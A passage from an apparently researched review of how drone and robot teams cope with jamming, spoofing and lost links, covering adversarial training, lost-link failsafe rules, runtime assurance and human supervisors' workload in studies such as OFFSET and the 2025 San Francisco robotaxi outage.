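With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99. Suppose $R$ is 0.35 and a false picture changes the chance that a drone slows down from 50 to 43 per cent, with the drone otherwise holding its speed. Then $B$ is about 0.01, and the limit is

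$$99 \times 0.35 \times \sqrt{0.02}\; Q_{\max} \approx 4.9\,Q_{\max}$$

Every reward in this study is zero or negative, so the total lies between $-Q_{\max}$ and zero and no drone can lose more than $Q_{\max}$. The guaranteed limit is nearly five times that maximum. It is informative only if $B$ is below about 0.0004, which in this example means that the chance of slowing down falls from 50 per cent to no less than about 48.6 per cent. Even then, it applies to average reward, which combines near-collisions with small penalties for closeness and changes of speed, so it does not usefully limit the number of near-collisions. The formula is better read as a reason for the invariance penalty, since a smaller $B$ means a smaller possible loss.

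### Lost, late and altered messages

A simple way to prepare a policy for lost messages is to drop messages at random during training. Jiang (2026), in *UC-PSRO*, tried this with 25 simulated drones that had to cross a map to a defended objective, past jammers that cut all links within a certain radius. During training, a gradually rising share of the remaining links also failed. The tests used fixed shares:

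| Extra links dropped in the test | Success, ordinary training | Success, training with dropped links | Success, hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 35% | 100% |
| 25% | 23% | 40% | 100% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 35% | 62% | 100% |

Training with communication losses helped, but the drones did better with fewer links, which Jiang calls counter-intuitive. This may be because training ended with the heaviest losses, far from the full-contact condition. Results across the five training runs had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. The policy also received the current loss rate as an input, which a real drone would have to estimate.

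The hand-written rule in the last column, which draws drones towards the objective and pushes them away from threats and each other, succeeded every time. The task therefore needed little communication between drones, and the learned policies failed mostly because they had not mastered it within a short training budget. The rise from 35 to 62 per cent is thus not strong evidence of resistance to jamming.

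Another approach trains the policy with full contact and adds a second network that guesses what a missing message would have contained. Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, improved such a predictor by giving more weight in its training to moments when the team did better than the critic expected. They tested it on five simulated tasks with two to four agents. Losing all contact hurt the team in three of them (scores closer to zero are better):

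| Task | Full contact | No contact, standard predictor | No contact, improved predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent sees the target, the other sees where both agents are | −24 | −103 | −38 |
| Two agents, each seeing only one coordinate | −154 | −214 | −189 |
| Four agents, each seeing only one coordinate | −834 | −1,264 | −1,134 |

The improved predictor avoided about five sixths of the loss in score in the first task but only about 30 per cent in the task with four agents. In the other two tasks, scores barely changed even without contact, so those tasks are a poor test of either predictor. In the runs with some contact, messages were lost at random, and Kafadar and colleagues leave bursts of lost messages to later work.

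Prediction also creates a safety risk. The policy treats a predicted message as a real one, so the agent continues with no indication that it has lost contact. A drone that has relied on predictions for a minute should leave more room around its teammates, but it can do so only if the policy also receives the age of its information.

Some controllers tolerate message losses that were absent from their training. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports tests of four simulated agents trained without losses, with 50 runs at each loss rate. The agents plan a short series of moves and keep revising it with whatever messages arrive. Success declined gradually as losses rose, although only one agent finished the task in the illustrated run with 95 per cent of messages missing. Frequent replanning limits how long an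 agent acts on any one outdated message.

Late messages need different treatment, since a stale position can be worse than none. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, score each message by how much it helps compared with no message, minus a penalty for how far the delay distorts the decision. An agent requests messages only from teammates whose predicted score is positive, and senders include a forecast of what they will observe by the time the message arrives. In simulated navigation, pursuit and StarCraft combat tasks, this method performed better on average than other ways of communicating. The delays were random but had a fixed maximum, whereas a jammer can hold up messages for as long as it keeps transmitting.

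A hostile message is harder to deal with than a missing one because it looks normal. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) studied an adversary that alters only the messages one agent receives. Attacks that selected which messages to alter, and when, did more damage than earlier attacks, particularly in complex tasks and against the more robust communication methods. Possible defences include detecting and repairing suspicious messages, and training against an adversary that controls the channel. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) argues that such methods typically need extra rounds of communication, which add overhead to both training and use. Jamming reduces the capacity available for these extra rounds.

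### The Chinese swarm simulation of 2026

In June 2026 several news outlets reported that Chinese researchers had developed a drone swarm that keeps finding and attacking targets under jamming, with a success rate of 100 per cent. The result came from a simulation in which, according to IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns*, ten drones searched a 100 km by 100 km area, dealt with every assigned target and took 6.6 milliseconds per decision.

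*Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations* (2026), by Zhang, Fu and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University and Xidian University, describes a method in which each drone keeps a map of how nearby drones, targets and unsearched areas relate to one another, remembers its earlier observations, and learns which incoming messages to rely on. The abstract reports a 94 per cent success rate when the drones' radio range is extremely short, and a 37.14 per cent improvement in task completion over traditional rule-based methods. It also reports that the method makes decisions in milliseconds, compared with seconds for a method that optimises the whole plan.

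Ten drones searching 10,000 square kilometres have 1,000 square kilometres each to cover. If the short-range test used the same area, the drones were probably out of contact most of the time, and the 94 per cent mainly measures how well each one searches alone. A run with no messages would show how much coordination added. The rule-based comparison also depends heavily on the quality of the rules, as Jiang's results show. The drone news site DroneXL is sceptical of the 100 per cent score because a perfect result in a simulator depends as much on the simulator as on the software.

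The simulated disruption was also limited to missing messages, caused by shorter radio range and a broken-up network. SOFX's *China Unveils AI Drone Swarm Algorithm* (2026) reports that the researchers still want to make the method cope with delayed signals and corrupted data, and to test it in real flight on small onboard computers. The results therefore provide no evidence about how the method handles spoofed positions or false reports from a teammate.

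### Is it worth training against an adversary?

There is a good case for training a policy against worst-case errors when designers can say how large an error may be but cannot predict its form. Reflections, faulty receivers and spoofing can all produce a position error of up to 60 m, and a policy that withstands the worst error of that size should also withstand milder ones. In the drone study, this training did not make normal flight less safe, and it requires no extra equipment on the drone.

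The objection to training a policy on corrupted inputs is that it protects only against the disruptions someone modelled. A false position that drifts by 20 cm per second, the fastest rate in Park and Yoo's simulations of slow spoofing, passes the 60 m bound after five minutes. Long before that, it breaks the assumption that errors come and go independently. Zongo and colleagues tested their policy on the same kind of false picture they had used to train it, so their results do not show how it would handle disruptions they had not modelled.

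The largest body of relevant evidence supports the view that robustness to one kind of disturbance does not reliably carry over to another. Li and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments on simulated robot hands, quadrotors, traffic control and power grids, with 13 kinds of disturbance. A policy's tolerance of false observations poorly predicted its tolerance of disturbed actions or altered physical conditions, and tolerance of small errors across the whole team poorly predicted tolerance of a large error in one agent. The evidence is indirect because most of these policies were trained without an adversary, but the researchers point to two methods that did train for robustness and had the same limitation. Agents trained with M3DDPG withstood small disturbances to every agent but failed when one agent suffered a large disturbance. Agents trained with EIR-MAPPO withstood disturbed actions but remained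 vulnerable to false observations. None of the 13 disturbances was a lost message, so it remains unclear how well tolerance of false positions carries over to jamming.

The policies that performed best during severe disturbances (robustness) also did not reliably recover best afterwards (resilience). Zongo and colleagues kept the corruption rate constant, so their tests measured only robustness.

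Some of the benefit of adversarial training may be easier to get by tuning ordinary training settings. Li and colleagues adjusted settings such as how fast the critic learns and which version of the policy to keep, and improved robustness by about 35 per cent and recovery by about 60 per cent on average. The same adjustments improved the robustness of a method already designed for robustness by about 66 per cent. An adversarially trained policy should therefore have to outperform both a well-tuned ordinary policy and a good hand-written rule.

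Adversarial training is still useful for brief, bounded errors, when the policy has to keep flying sensibly until good data returns. If a false position persists, the team also needs an independent reference to detect the error, because a policy trained to react less to false inputs may also react less to true but unusual ones.

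## What the machines do when contact is lost

A policy can bridge a short gap in its messages, but an agent also needs a lost-link rule that sets whether it holds, returns, lands or carries on if contact does not come back. On many small drones, this rule is a few settings chosen before take-off with a single machine in mind. In a team, the same settings can put agents in each other's way or leave them following different orders.

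### Deciding that contact is lost

A failing link often weakens before it is lost completely. *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, a NASA study of uncrewed cargo aircraft by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, compares this to a phone call on a train entering a long tunnel, where fragments of speech still get through for a while. Autopilots use a timer to determine when the link is lost. The ground station sends a short "heartbeat" message, usually once a second on a radio link. According to *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, part of the documentation for the MAVLink drone messaging standard, the receiver typically treats the other side as disconnected after four or five missed messages.

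A heartbeat shows only that the link from the supervisor to the drone works. The FAA's *UAS Lost Link* (2016) counts a failure in either direction as a lost link. If jamming near the ground station blocks a drone's reports, the supervisor no longer knows where the drone is, but the drone still receives heartbeats, so its lost-link rule does not trigger.

Waiting times vary widely. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, the manual for a popular open-source autopilot, lists a default of 5 seconds. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a manual from the drone maker DeltaQuad, gives 60 seconds. The international procedure that Sakakeeny and colleagues describe for large aircraft allows 30 seconds near an airport and four minutes elsewhere. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers 75 m in 5 seconds and 900 m in 60 seconds.

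A short timer causes false alarms. If a quarter of heartbeats fail independently, a drone that declares the link lost after five misses in a row will do so about every 23 minutes, and a team of twelve will have a false alarm about every two minutes. Waiting for ten misses would reduce this to about once every 16 days for each drone, though false alarms would be much more frequent if losses came in bursts. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, from PX4, another open-source autopilot, describes a compromise in which, by default, the drone first holds for a set time after most failures so that the user can intervene.

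### Hold, return, land or carry on

| Response | When it is safe | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The interruption is short and the agent knows where it is | The jammer stays on and the battery runs down, or the agent has no position and drifts with the wind |
| Return | The way home is clear and leads out of the interference | The position is missing or false, the stored home is wrong, or something stands in the way |
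| Land | The ground below is open and empty | The agent is over water, a road or a crowd |
| Continue the stored task | Nothing important has changed since the last order | The supervisor needs to change the task or stop it |
| Keep obeying the last command | The gap lasts a second or two | The gap lasts longer, because a command such as "fly north" has no end point |

Returning home is a common response to lost contact, and it can fail in several ways. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety Emergency Incidents* (2022) found that DJI drones had no other fallback, so crews had to set a suitable return height before take-off. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) identifies the return function as the most common cause of fly-away drones. Impatient owners often took off before the drone had stored its new home location, so it headed for a previous one, which could be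 several states away. This finding comes from online discussions, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs.

Returning home also usually requires satellite navigation, which the same opponent may be jamming. ArduPilot lands the drone instead if the GPS position is unusable. *Failsafe Mechanism Design of Multicopters Based on Supervisory Control Theory* (2017) requires the same response if the inertial sensors or compass fail on the way home. Under the rules that *DesCert* (2022) sets out for an example drone, a drone without GPS hovers for five seconds, then flies to its last completed waypoint on inertial sensors alone and lands there. If that flight takes a minute, the accelerometer error in the earlier example would put the drone 18 m off. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) adds that a drone that can neither fly on nor land safely should, as a last resort,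 stop its motors and open a parachute.

A spoofed receiver passes these checks if it appears healthy. If it reports a position 500 m too far east, the drone returns to a point 500 m west of its home and lands there.

### Safe rules that clash in a team

Suppose twelve drones are searching along an arc 1 km from their base, 100 m apart, when jamming cuts all their links. If they all turn back towards the same point at the same speed and height, the gap between neighbours shrinks in proportion to their distance from home. At 50 m out the gap is only 5 m, no larger than many navigation errors. The drones can't coordinate a landing order without their links. Giving each drone its own return height beforehand would help, but US rules normally limit small drones to about 120 m, and heights spaced 10 m apart would take up 110 m of that.

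A standard lost-link route can also bring an aircraft into more conflicts than continuing on its flight plan. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated cargo aircraft approaching Fort Worth among about 4,700 recorded flights, which did not react to them. From the south-east, the standard route crossed the busiest airspace. Aircraft on that route came too close to a median of eight others, compared with seven on the ordinary flight plan and four on a detour. With eleven flights per route, the difference between seven and eight means little, but the detour's advantage is substantial.

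Drones with identical settings can still behave differently. At the edge of a jammed area, ArduPilot drones set to return when they lose the link would fly home if they still had GPS, but land where they were if they had lost that too. Drones outside the area would continue the task. PX4 applies the most severe response when several failures occur together, so drones running it can diverge in the same way.

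A recall order may reach only some of the drones in a group. If each of twelve drones has a 90 per cent chance of receiving it, there is only a 28 per cent chance that all of them will. When a drone that was relaying messages responds to the recall, it may cut off the drones that missed the order, so they won't receive it if it is repeated. Confirmations don't fully solve the problem, because they can be lost too. It is more reliable to give the drones permissions that expire unless the supervisor renews them. Every drone then stops by a known time, even if it receives nothing, provided its clock is roughly right.

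### A team that splits and reconnects

Four drones, A to D, are searching a valley for a missing walker. The valley has eight sectors, two for each drone, and the supervisor's link runs through A. If a drone loses contact with the supervisor, it carries on for ten minutes and then returns.

1. At minute 10, interference breaks the link between B and C. A and B can still reach the supervisor, but C and D can reach only each other.
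2. At minute 12, the supervisor learns that a helicopter will land in sector 6 and orders every drone to keep out. The order does not reach C, which flies into sector 6 as planned.
3. At minute 14, A and B have received nothing from the other pair for four minutes, and their software gives sector 8 to B. D is already on its way there. Each pair has also agreed on its own height, 105 m for A and B and 155 m for C and D, as in the earlier example of consensus.
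4. At minute 17, B comes close enough to D to restore contact. The averaging procedure starts to bring all four drones to 130 m, which removes the vertical gap between B and D just as they converge on sector 8.

To reconnect safely, the drones should first hold their altitudes and exchange positions. They should then adopt the supervisor's newest order, which takes C out of sector 6, and combine their lists of finished sectors before they renegotiate the remaining work. *CC-OPI* notes that tasks can keep passing back and forth between agents if they compare only bids.

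If C and D had already turned back, ArduPilot would have kept them in return mode even after contact with the supervisor was restored, until someone changed the mode. This stops a drone from switching back and forth when the link is unsteady, but it means the supervisor has to change each drone's mode, possibly for all of them at once.

A group can also go looking for the others. Marchukov and Montano (2025), in *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes*, simulated seven robots that had to form a relay chain after closed doors and new obstacles had split them up. Each group makes its own plan and predicts the neighbouring groups' plans from what they are likely to know. If a group predicts that a neighbour will head for the wrong place, it sends a robot to intercept that neighbour and pass on the new information. The method is guaranteed to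 work only if the surroundings change more slowly than the team responds and one group eventually has the correct picture. A moving jammer could violate the first condition, and robots cannot see the edge of the interference as they can see a closed door. C and D also could not have predicted the order about the helicopter.

In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), a group of physical robots deliberately split in two to find missing robots, and all of them later rejoined. Their movement errors rose during the reorganisation and then settled, which is a reason to leave more room between agents during a merger.

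### A simple controller in reserve

Some protection has to work without waiting for contact or a timer. In runtime assurance, a monitor tracks a complex controller, such as a learned policy, and switches control to a simple, trusted one when the agent nears a safety limit. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes this arrangement as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software. The monitor only has to check whether the agent can still be kept safe, which does not require information about how the complex controller works.

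For a drone approaching a wall or a forbidden area, the monitor must act at a distance of at least

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ the reaction time, $a$ the braking rate and $e$ the largest position error. At 15 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking at 5 m/s² and an error of 5 m, the distance is 30.5 m.

The guarantee depends on $e$. If spoofing shifts the drone's estimated position 60 m away from the wall, the monitor still shows 60 m of free space when the drone hits the wall, so it never intervenes. The trusted controller also fails because it uses the same false position as the complex one. Measuring the distance to the wall with lidar would avoid this error, but no sensor can detect a boundary that exists only on a map. During jamming, the margin can at least grow with the expected error. With the inertial drift in the earlier example,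 the margin would be about 44 m after one minute and 476 m after five, by which time the drone may have no permitted area left.

Drones need more room to avoid a teammate. Two flying head-on at 15 m/s need 61 m to stop, with the same allowance for error on each side, and each second since the last position report can add as much as 15 m. The backup manoeuvre also has to work for the whole team, because two drones that both climb to avoid a collision may still hit each other. According to the guidebook, defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge, the checks can add to the computing load, and the monitor itself needs to be verified.

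### Planning to work without contact

A team can plan from the start as if it will never have a communication link, rather than react when one is lost. In the study by Gaiewski and colleagues, vehicles can report only by coming home, and every square of an artificial map has some chance of disabling a vehicle. The chance of surviving a route is the product of the chances of surviving each square on it. Nine stops are enough to observe the whole map. The planners know the risks exactly, the threats do not move, and the vehicles fail independently.

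With three vehicles, the three plans compare as follows. The average losses follow from the return probabilities that the study reports:

| Plan | Chance of success | Vehicles lost per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient: the vehicles divide the stops | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Robust: every vehicle visits every stop | 0.976 | 0.87 |
| Resilient: the vehicles divide the stops, and survivors repeat any failed route | 0.98 | about 0.4 |

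The robust plan loses more than twice as many vehicles as the efficient one because each vehicle has to visit the most dangerous places. Each vehicle also travels further. The robust plan needs four vehicles for a 99 per cent chance of success on the original map, but it needed five or six when the researchers randomly changed the risk of each square by up to 0.02.

Most of the danger comes from one stop. A direct flight there from the base succeeds 86 per cent of the time, compared with at least 98 per cent for any other stop. Under the efficient plan, the vehicle that goes there has a 73 per cent chance of returning, and the other two have 96 and 97 per cent. If losses were independent, sending three vehicles on that route and one on each of the others would raise the chance of success from 68 to about 92 per cent. Gaiewski and colleagues suggest this kind of selective overlap for future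 work.

The model leaves out navigation errors, so a vehicle either stays on its route or is lost. It also doesn't allow for a vehicle to receive new orders before it returns.

### Timid and permissive rules

An overly cautious rule ends the task too early. In *DesCert*, the drone returns home for good after three losses of contact, even if the link recovers each time. With a three-second timer and a quarter of heartbeats lost at random, this would happen after about four minutes even without an opponent. An opponent could end the mission by briefly interrupting the link three times. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* suggests that drones under one operator could return automatically when they meet electronic warfare. This might save the drones, but it would let one jammer turn back the whole group.

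A permissive rule prevents this by having the machine ignore the loss of contact. ArduPilot's *Rover Failsafes* says this option is also available for ground vehicles and boats during stored missions. Interference with the command link then doesn't stop the mission, but the supervisor can't stop it either, which is how C ended up in the helicopter's landing area.

An expiring permission is a compromise between stopping as soon as contact is lost and continuing indefinitely. If it lasts ten minutes, an opponent has to keep jamming for up to ten minutes to end the task, but a drone flying at 15 m/s can travel 9 km on outdated orders in that time. The right limit depends on what the agent could do while out of contact. A drone photographing empty farmland can have a long limit, while permission to drop a package or enter shared airspace should expire almost at once. Armed machines also face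 legal limits on what they may do out of contact.

Stopping has its own risks. In a 2025 US Navy test, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it. When a permission expires, each agent should therefore leave by a preplanned route, with its own altitude and landing site, unless it can no longer navigate.

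## The workload of human supervisors

Lost-link rules can keep agents safe for a while, but a human supervisor usually has to find out which agents have stopped, which have gone home and which received the last order, and then resume the task. Workload is the demand that such work places on a person's limited capacity. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) divides it into cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical parts. People tend to perform worse when their workload is too high (overload) or so low that their attention drifts (underload).

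### Measuring workload

In NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their own effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the questionnaire is widely accepted but always retrospective, so it cannot guide adjustments during the task. A single score for a long shift can also hide a short crisis. Researchers can instead ask for quick ratings while people work, but the questions interrupt them and may go unasked when they matter most. On one of the hardest shifts that Adams and colleagues studied, only one scheduled rating coincided with very high workload, and the experimenter missed it because of a distraction.

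Sensors that track heart rate, breathing, pupil size or brain activity give a continuous reading without interrupting anyone, but many of these signals also respond to stress and fatigue. In the same study, software that relied partly on heart and breathing rates put one person's physical workload in the overload range at times when they were hardly moving.

Performance measures, such as errors and completion times, show whether the job gets done. But people can often maintain their performance by trying harder, so it may not drop until they have no capacity left. Good automation can also hide a supervisor's confusion. Each measure is therefore more convincing when another gives a consistent result.

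### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise to a required standard. A common estimate is

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. The supervisor can attend to other robots while one works alone, and the "plus one" counts that robot.

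Suppose that one person supervises twenty vehicles and each needs 20 seconds of attention every ten minutes. Interference can both shorten the neglect time, because the vehicles run into more trouble, and lengthen the interaction time, because the supervisor has less information about each one. If each vehicle then needs 30 seconds every five minutes, the demand triples:

| | Normal | Under interference |
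|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 580 s | 270 s |
| Interaction time | 20 s | 30 s |
| Fan-out | 30 | 10 |
| Share of the supervisor's time that twenty vehicles need | 67% | 200% |

A person can't work at 200 per cent, so vehicles have to wait. If a vehicle stops while it waits, and the supervisor helps one every 30 seconds without a break, each of the twenty vehicles gets a turn every ten minutes. It works for four and a half of those minutes, waits for five and gets help for half a minute. About ten vehicles are idle at any moment.

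The formula also assumes that vehicles need help independently of one another, but a jammer that covers the whole team makes them all need help at once. At the normal 20 seconds per vehicle, the last of twenty waits more than six minutes, although the average demand is only 67 per cent. At 30 seconds, it waits nine and a half minutes. Many small drones can fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on one battery, so this delay could use up most of a flight.

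Vehicles can also get in each other's way, so the supervisor has to help them in a particular order. Switching between vehicles takes time, which the simple formula leaves out unless the researcher counts it as part of the interaction. Hunt and colleagues conclude that a universal limit on swarm size is impractical because fan-out varies so much with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour.

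### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The most ambitious field study comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Adams and colleagues studied two commanders from one of its teams during the final exercise, at an army training site at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Each commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a building with no view of the vehicles. Most orders assigned a whole job, such as surveying a building, and software could choose suitable vehicles and plan their routes. The commanders could also launch large groups of vehicles with a plan prepared beforehand.

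The fleet combined small drones and ground robots with simulated vehicles, which the commander directed in the same way as real ones. On one two-hour shift, a single commander deployed 103 different vehicles, including simulated ones, though not all 103 were active at once.

Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 as the threshold for overload. Across twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (about 3 per cent) reached that threshold, equivalent to roughly half an hour in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 varied robots on realistic missions.

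Overload was concentrated in particular periods, which the average does not show. On a day when visitors came to watch, the team tried to launch all 91 physical vehicles at once and keep as many as possible moving. In the first 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the workload estimates were in the overload range, partly because the commander was giving extra orders to free vehicles that had blocked one another. The longest overload of that shift came later and lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many the exercise had put out of action and how many needed new batteries.

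The longest overload in the study lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and came the next day, while the team was struggling with its radio network. The vehicles communicated over LTE, a mobile-phone standard, and needed a clear line of sight to the base station, so they regularly lost contact. The designers had assumed the commander would have reliable links with little delay. During this shift, the network failed repeatedly for about an hour and a half, and each restart meant restarting every vehicle. The commander's overload came while the team was restarting its control software and new orders were not going through.

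Later in the same shift, the team launched physical vehicles in strong wind, but the commander's display received no position reports. Some drones began falling almost immediately. Teammates urged the commander to recall the others, but the first recall orders went out about six minutes after the launch, once the reports had returned. The other commander said the team was "flying blind" on another occasion, when it kept assigning tasks even though reports were at least half a minute late.

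The study attributes these failures to network and software faults and describes no deliberate jamming or spoofing. It therefore shows that a failing network can overload an expert for minutes at a time, but not how a supervisor would cope with an opponent who chooses the worst moment or sends believable false positions. The team could also stop, restart everything or switch to simulated vehicles when it had network trouble, which a team on a real task could not do.

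Both commanders were developers of the system and had worked on the project for four years. The commander also had help running the swarm from other people, who changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the software that passed on orders. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a different task, which would hide any peaks. Stress inflated the estimates of physical workload.

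A supervisor may be able to manage many vehicles if they rarely need help. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company, on its simulator. Their workload did not differ significantly whether 25 to 30 or 80 to 100 drones were in the air. It also stayed mostly normal when crewed aircraft came near or the weather turned bad. This fits the fan-out formula, in which a very long neglect time allows a very large fleet. But six pilots were too few to rule out a moderate effect, and all of them did the busiest trial second, after practising on an easier one. The trial did not include lost links.

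### Slow displays, poor images and vanishing drones

Some laboratory studies come closer to reproducing degraded communication, though each changes only one part of the problem. In *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli, 2021), 20 students directed simulated robots that pushed objects to a goal. The display updated either smoothly or with gaps of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. As the gaps grew, the students took longer and reported more workload. They gave about as many orders but waited longer between them. Two gave up at the longest gaps, and eleven said that 2.5 seconds had reached the limit of their frustration.

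The same students then worked in ten pairs, with gaps of 0.25 or 2.25 seconds. Pairs were fastest when both had the quick display and slowest when both had the slow one. When only one partner had the slow display, that person reported more effort, less trust in the system and a poorer understanding of what the robots were doing. Understanding of the partner's intentions did not differ significantly, probably because the partners could still talk without interruption. Under jamming, voice contact might fail too, and gaps could last for minutes.

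Degraded links can also force a team to send simpler data. In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) had 120 people direct simulated drones and judge whether images showed a casualty or something else, such as an animal. Everyone received low-quality images. One group could also request better ones, but had to wait while a drone flew back to take them.

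| | Low-quality images only | Could request better images |
|---|---|---|
| Images judged | 720 | 656 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 87% |
| Real casualties dismissed | 83 | 49 |
| Average reported workload | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Average reported trust | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The group with better information reported the higher workload. It had an extra decision to make for every image, whereas the other group could only guess and move on. A low workload score during jamming is therefore not reassuring in itself, because the supervisor may have little information to act on. Abioye and colleagues describe the two groups' overall performance as similar, but their combined score gives speed twice the weight of accuracy. For a rescue team, the difference between 83 and 49 dismissed casualties could easily matter more than speed.

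Jamming can also make drones disappear from the display and return later. To study changes in swarm size, Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the workload. After a small drop in swarm size, people tended to report more workload than when the swarm had been at the smaller size all along, and after a small rise they tended to report less than when it had been at the larger size all along. A supervisor's workload may therefore not fall much at first when two drones disappear from the display.

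When the number changed by eight or more, these effects on workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Several people described large jumps as surprising or stressful. The researchers had predicted that larger jumps would shift workload further from its usual level for that swarm size, but the shifts shrank. They interpret this as a mental "reset", which the experiment did not test directly. Participants also only had to watch. In a real team, a drone that vanishes from the display often adds work, because someone has to find out where it went.

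### Delayed information and premature orders

Delay can lead people to correct the same error twice. Suppose a supervisor orders a team to turn 20 degrees left, but the display lags by 30 seconds. After ten seconds the display shows no change, so the supervisor orders another 20 degrees. The team carries out both orders and ends up 20 degrees too far left. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, the students who waited longer between orders avoided this mistake but finished later.

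Even without delay, intervening too soon can make a swarm perform worse, because agents need time to settle after an order. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) lists this effect, which researchers call "neglect benevolence", among the factors that influence how people and swarms interact. For example, if a team needs 40 seconds to share out its tasks by auction and the supervisor changes the tasks every 30 seconds, the team never finishes a plan, even though each order may be sensible on its own.

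Interference makes it harder for a supervisor to judge how long to wait. Agents that lose messages take longer to agree, so a supervisor who has learned to wait 40 seconds may now need to wait two minutes. But silence could also mean that the order never arrived, in which case waiting achieves nothing. A display that shows which agents have acknowledged an order and are still negotiating would help distinguish these cases, at least for agents whose replies get through.

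The OFFSET exercise illustrates the pressure to intervene. When vehicles blocked one another after a launch, the commanders usually gave them time to clear the blockage on their own. On the day the visitors came, the commander started intervening earlier to get the swarm moving and became overloaded within the first five minutes. The study did not measure whether waiting would have cleared the vehicles sooner, so it provides evidence about workload but not about neglect benevolence.

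### Misplaced trust and sudden handovers

People who supervise reliable automation tend to stop checking it. According to Hussein and colleagues, they are less likely to notice a failure when the automation has worked consistently, and high workload and fatigue can make this complacency worse. After weeks of smooth operation, a supervisor may therefore miss the first signs of interference.

Too little trust in automation can also increase a supervisor's workload. One OFFSET commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles. It did not distinguish real drones from simulated ones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people in the launch area. The commander therefore had to pick vehicles one at a time, which left no attention for anything else. If interference makes supervisors doubt their automation, they may start making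 many small decisions themselves when they have the least time for them.

Displays can give supervisors false confidence. A drone flying at 15 m/s travels 450 m in half a minute, but its icon may stay where the last report placed it. The OFFSET interface showed whether each vehicle's reports were up to date. This helps with jamming but not spoofing, because a spoofed drone's reports are up to date but false. The supervisor's workload may also stay normal during spoofing, since nothing on the display calls for a decision.

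When the deception is discovered, or a situation arises that the software cannot handle, the supervisor suddenly has to take over. A supervisor who has been "out of the loop", or not following events closely, must first work out what is going on. If that takes 20 seconds for each of twelve drones, reviewing them all takes four minutes. By then the information about the first drone is almost four minutes old, and the supervisor may be basing decisions on a situation that has changed.

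A sudden handover is safer if the agents first enter a state they can maintain without help, such as holding position with enough battery in reserve. Even then, supervisors can face a second surge of work when contact returns, because every agent reports at once what it did while out of contact.

### When robotaxis asked for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Although no jamming was involved, the event shows what happens when one cause makes many autonomous vehicles need help at the same time. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, gives its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights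 that day, but the outage caused what the company called a "concentrated spike" in requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

Waymo reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The company said at a later hearing that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any given time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, or at least 35 for each person on duty. A car that asks for confirmation waits until someone answers, which normally happens quickly. This staffing ratio can work when cars ask at different times, as the fan-out formula assumes.

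Accounts differ on how much the radio links contributed. CBS News reported that mobile service failed, that the cars lost contact with their base, and that there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also says that the power cut knocked out mobile networks. Waymo mentions only the backlog. More staff would shorten a backlog but could not help a car that had no connection. Both problems may have occurred in different places, and the published figures do not show how many cars each stopped.

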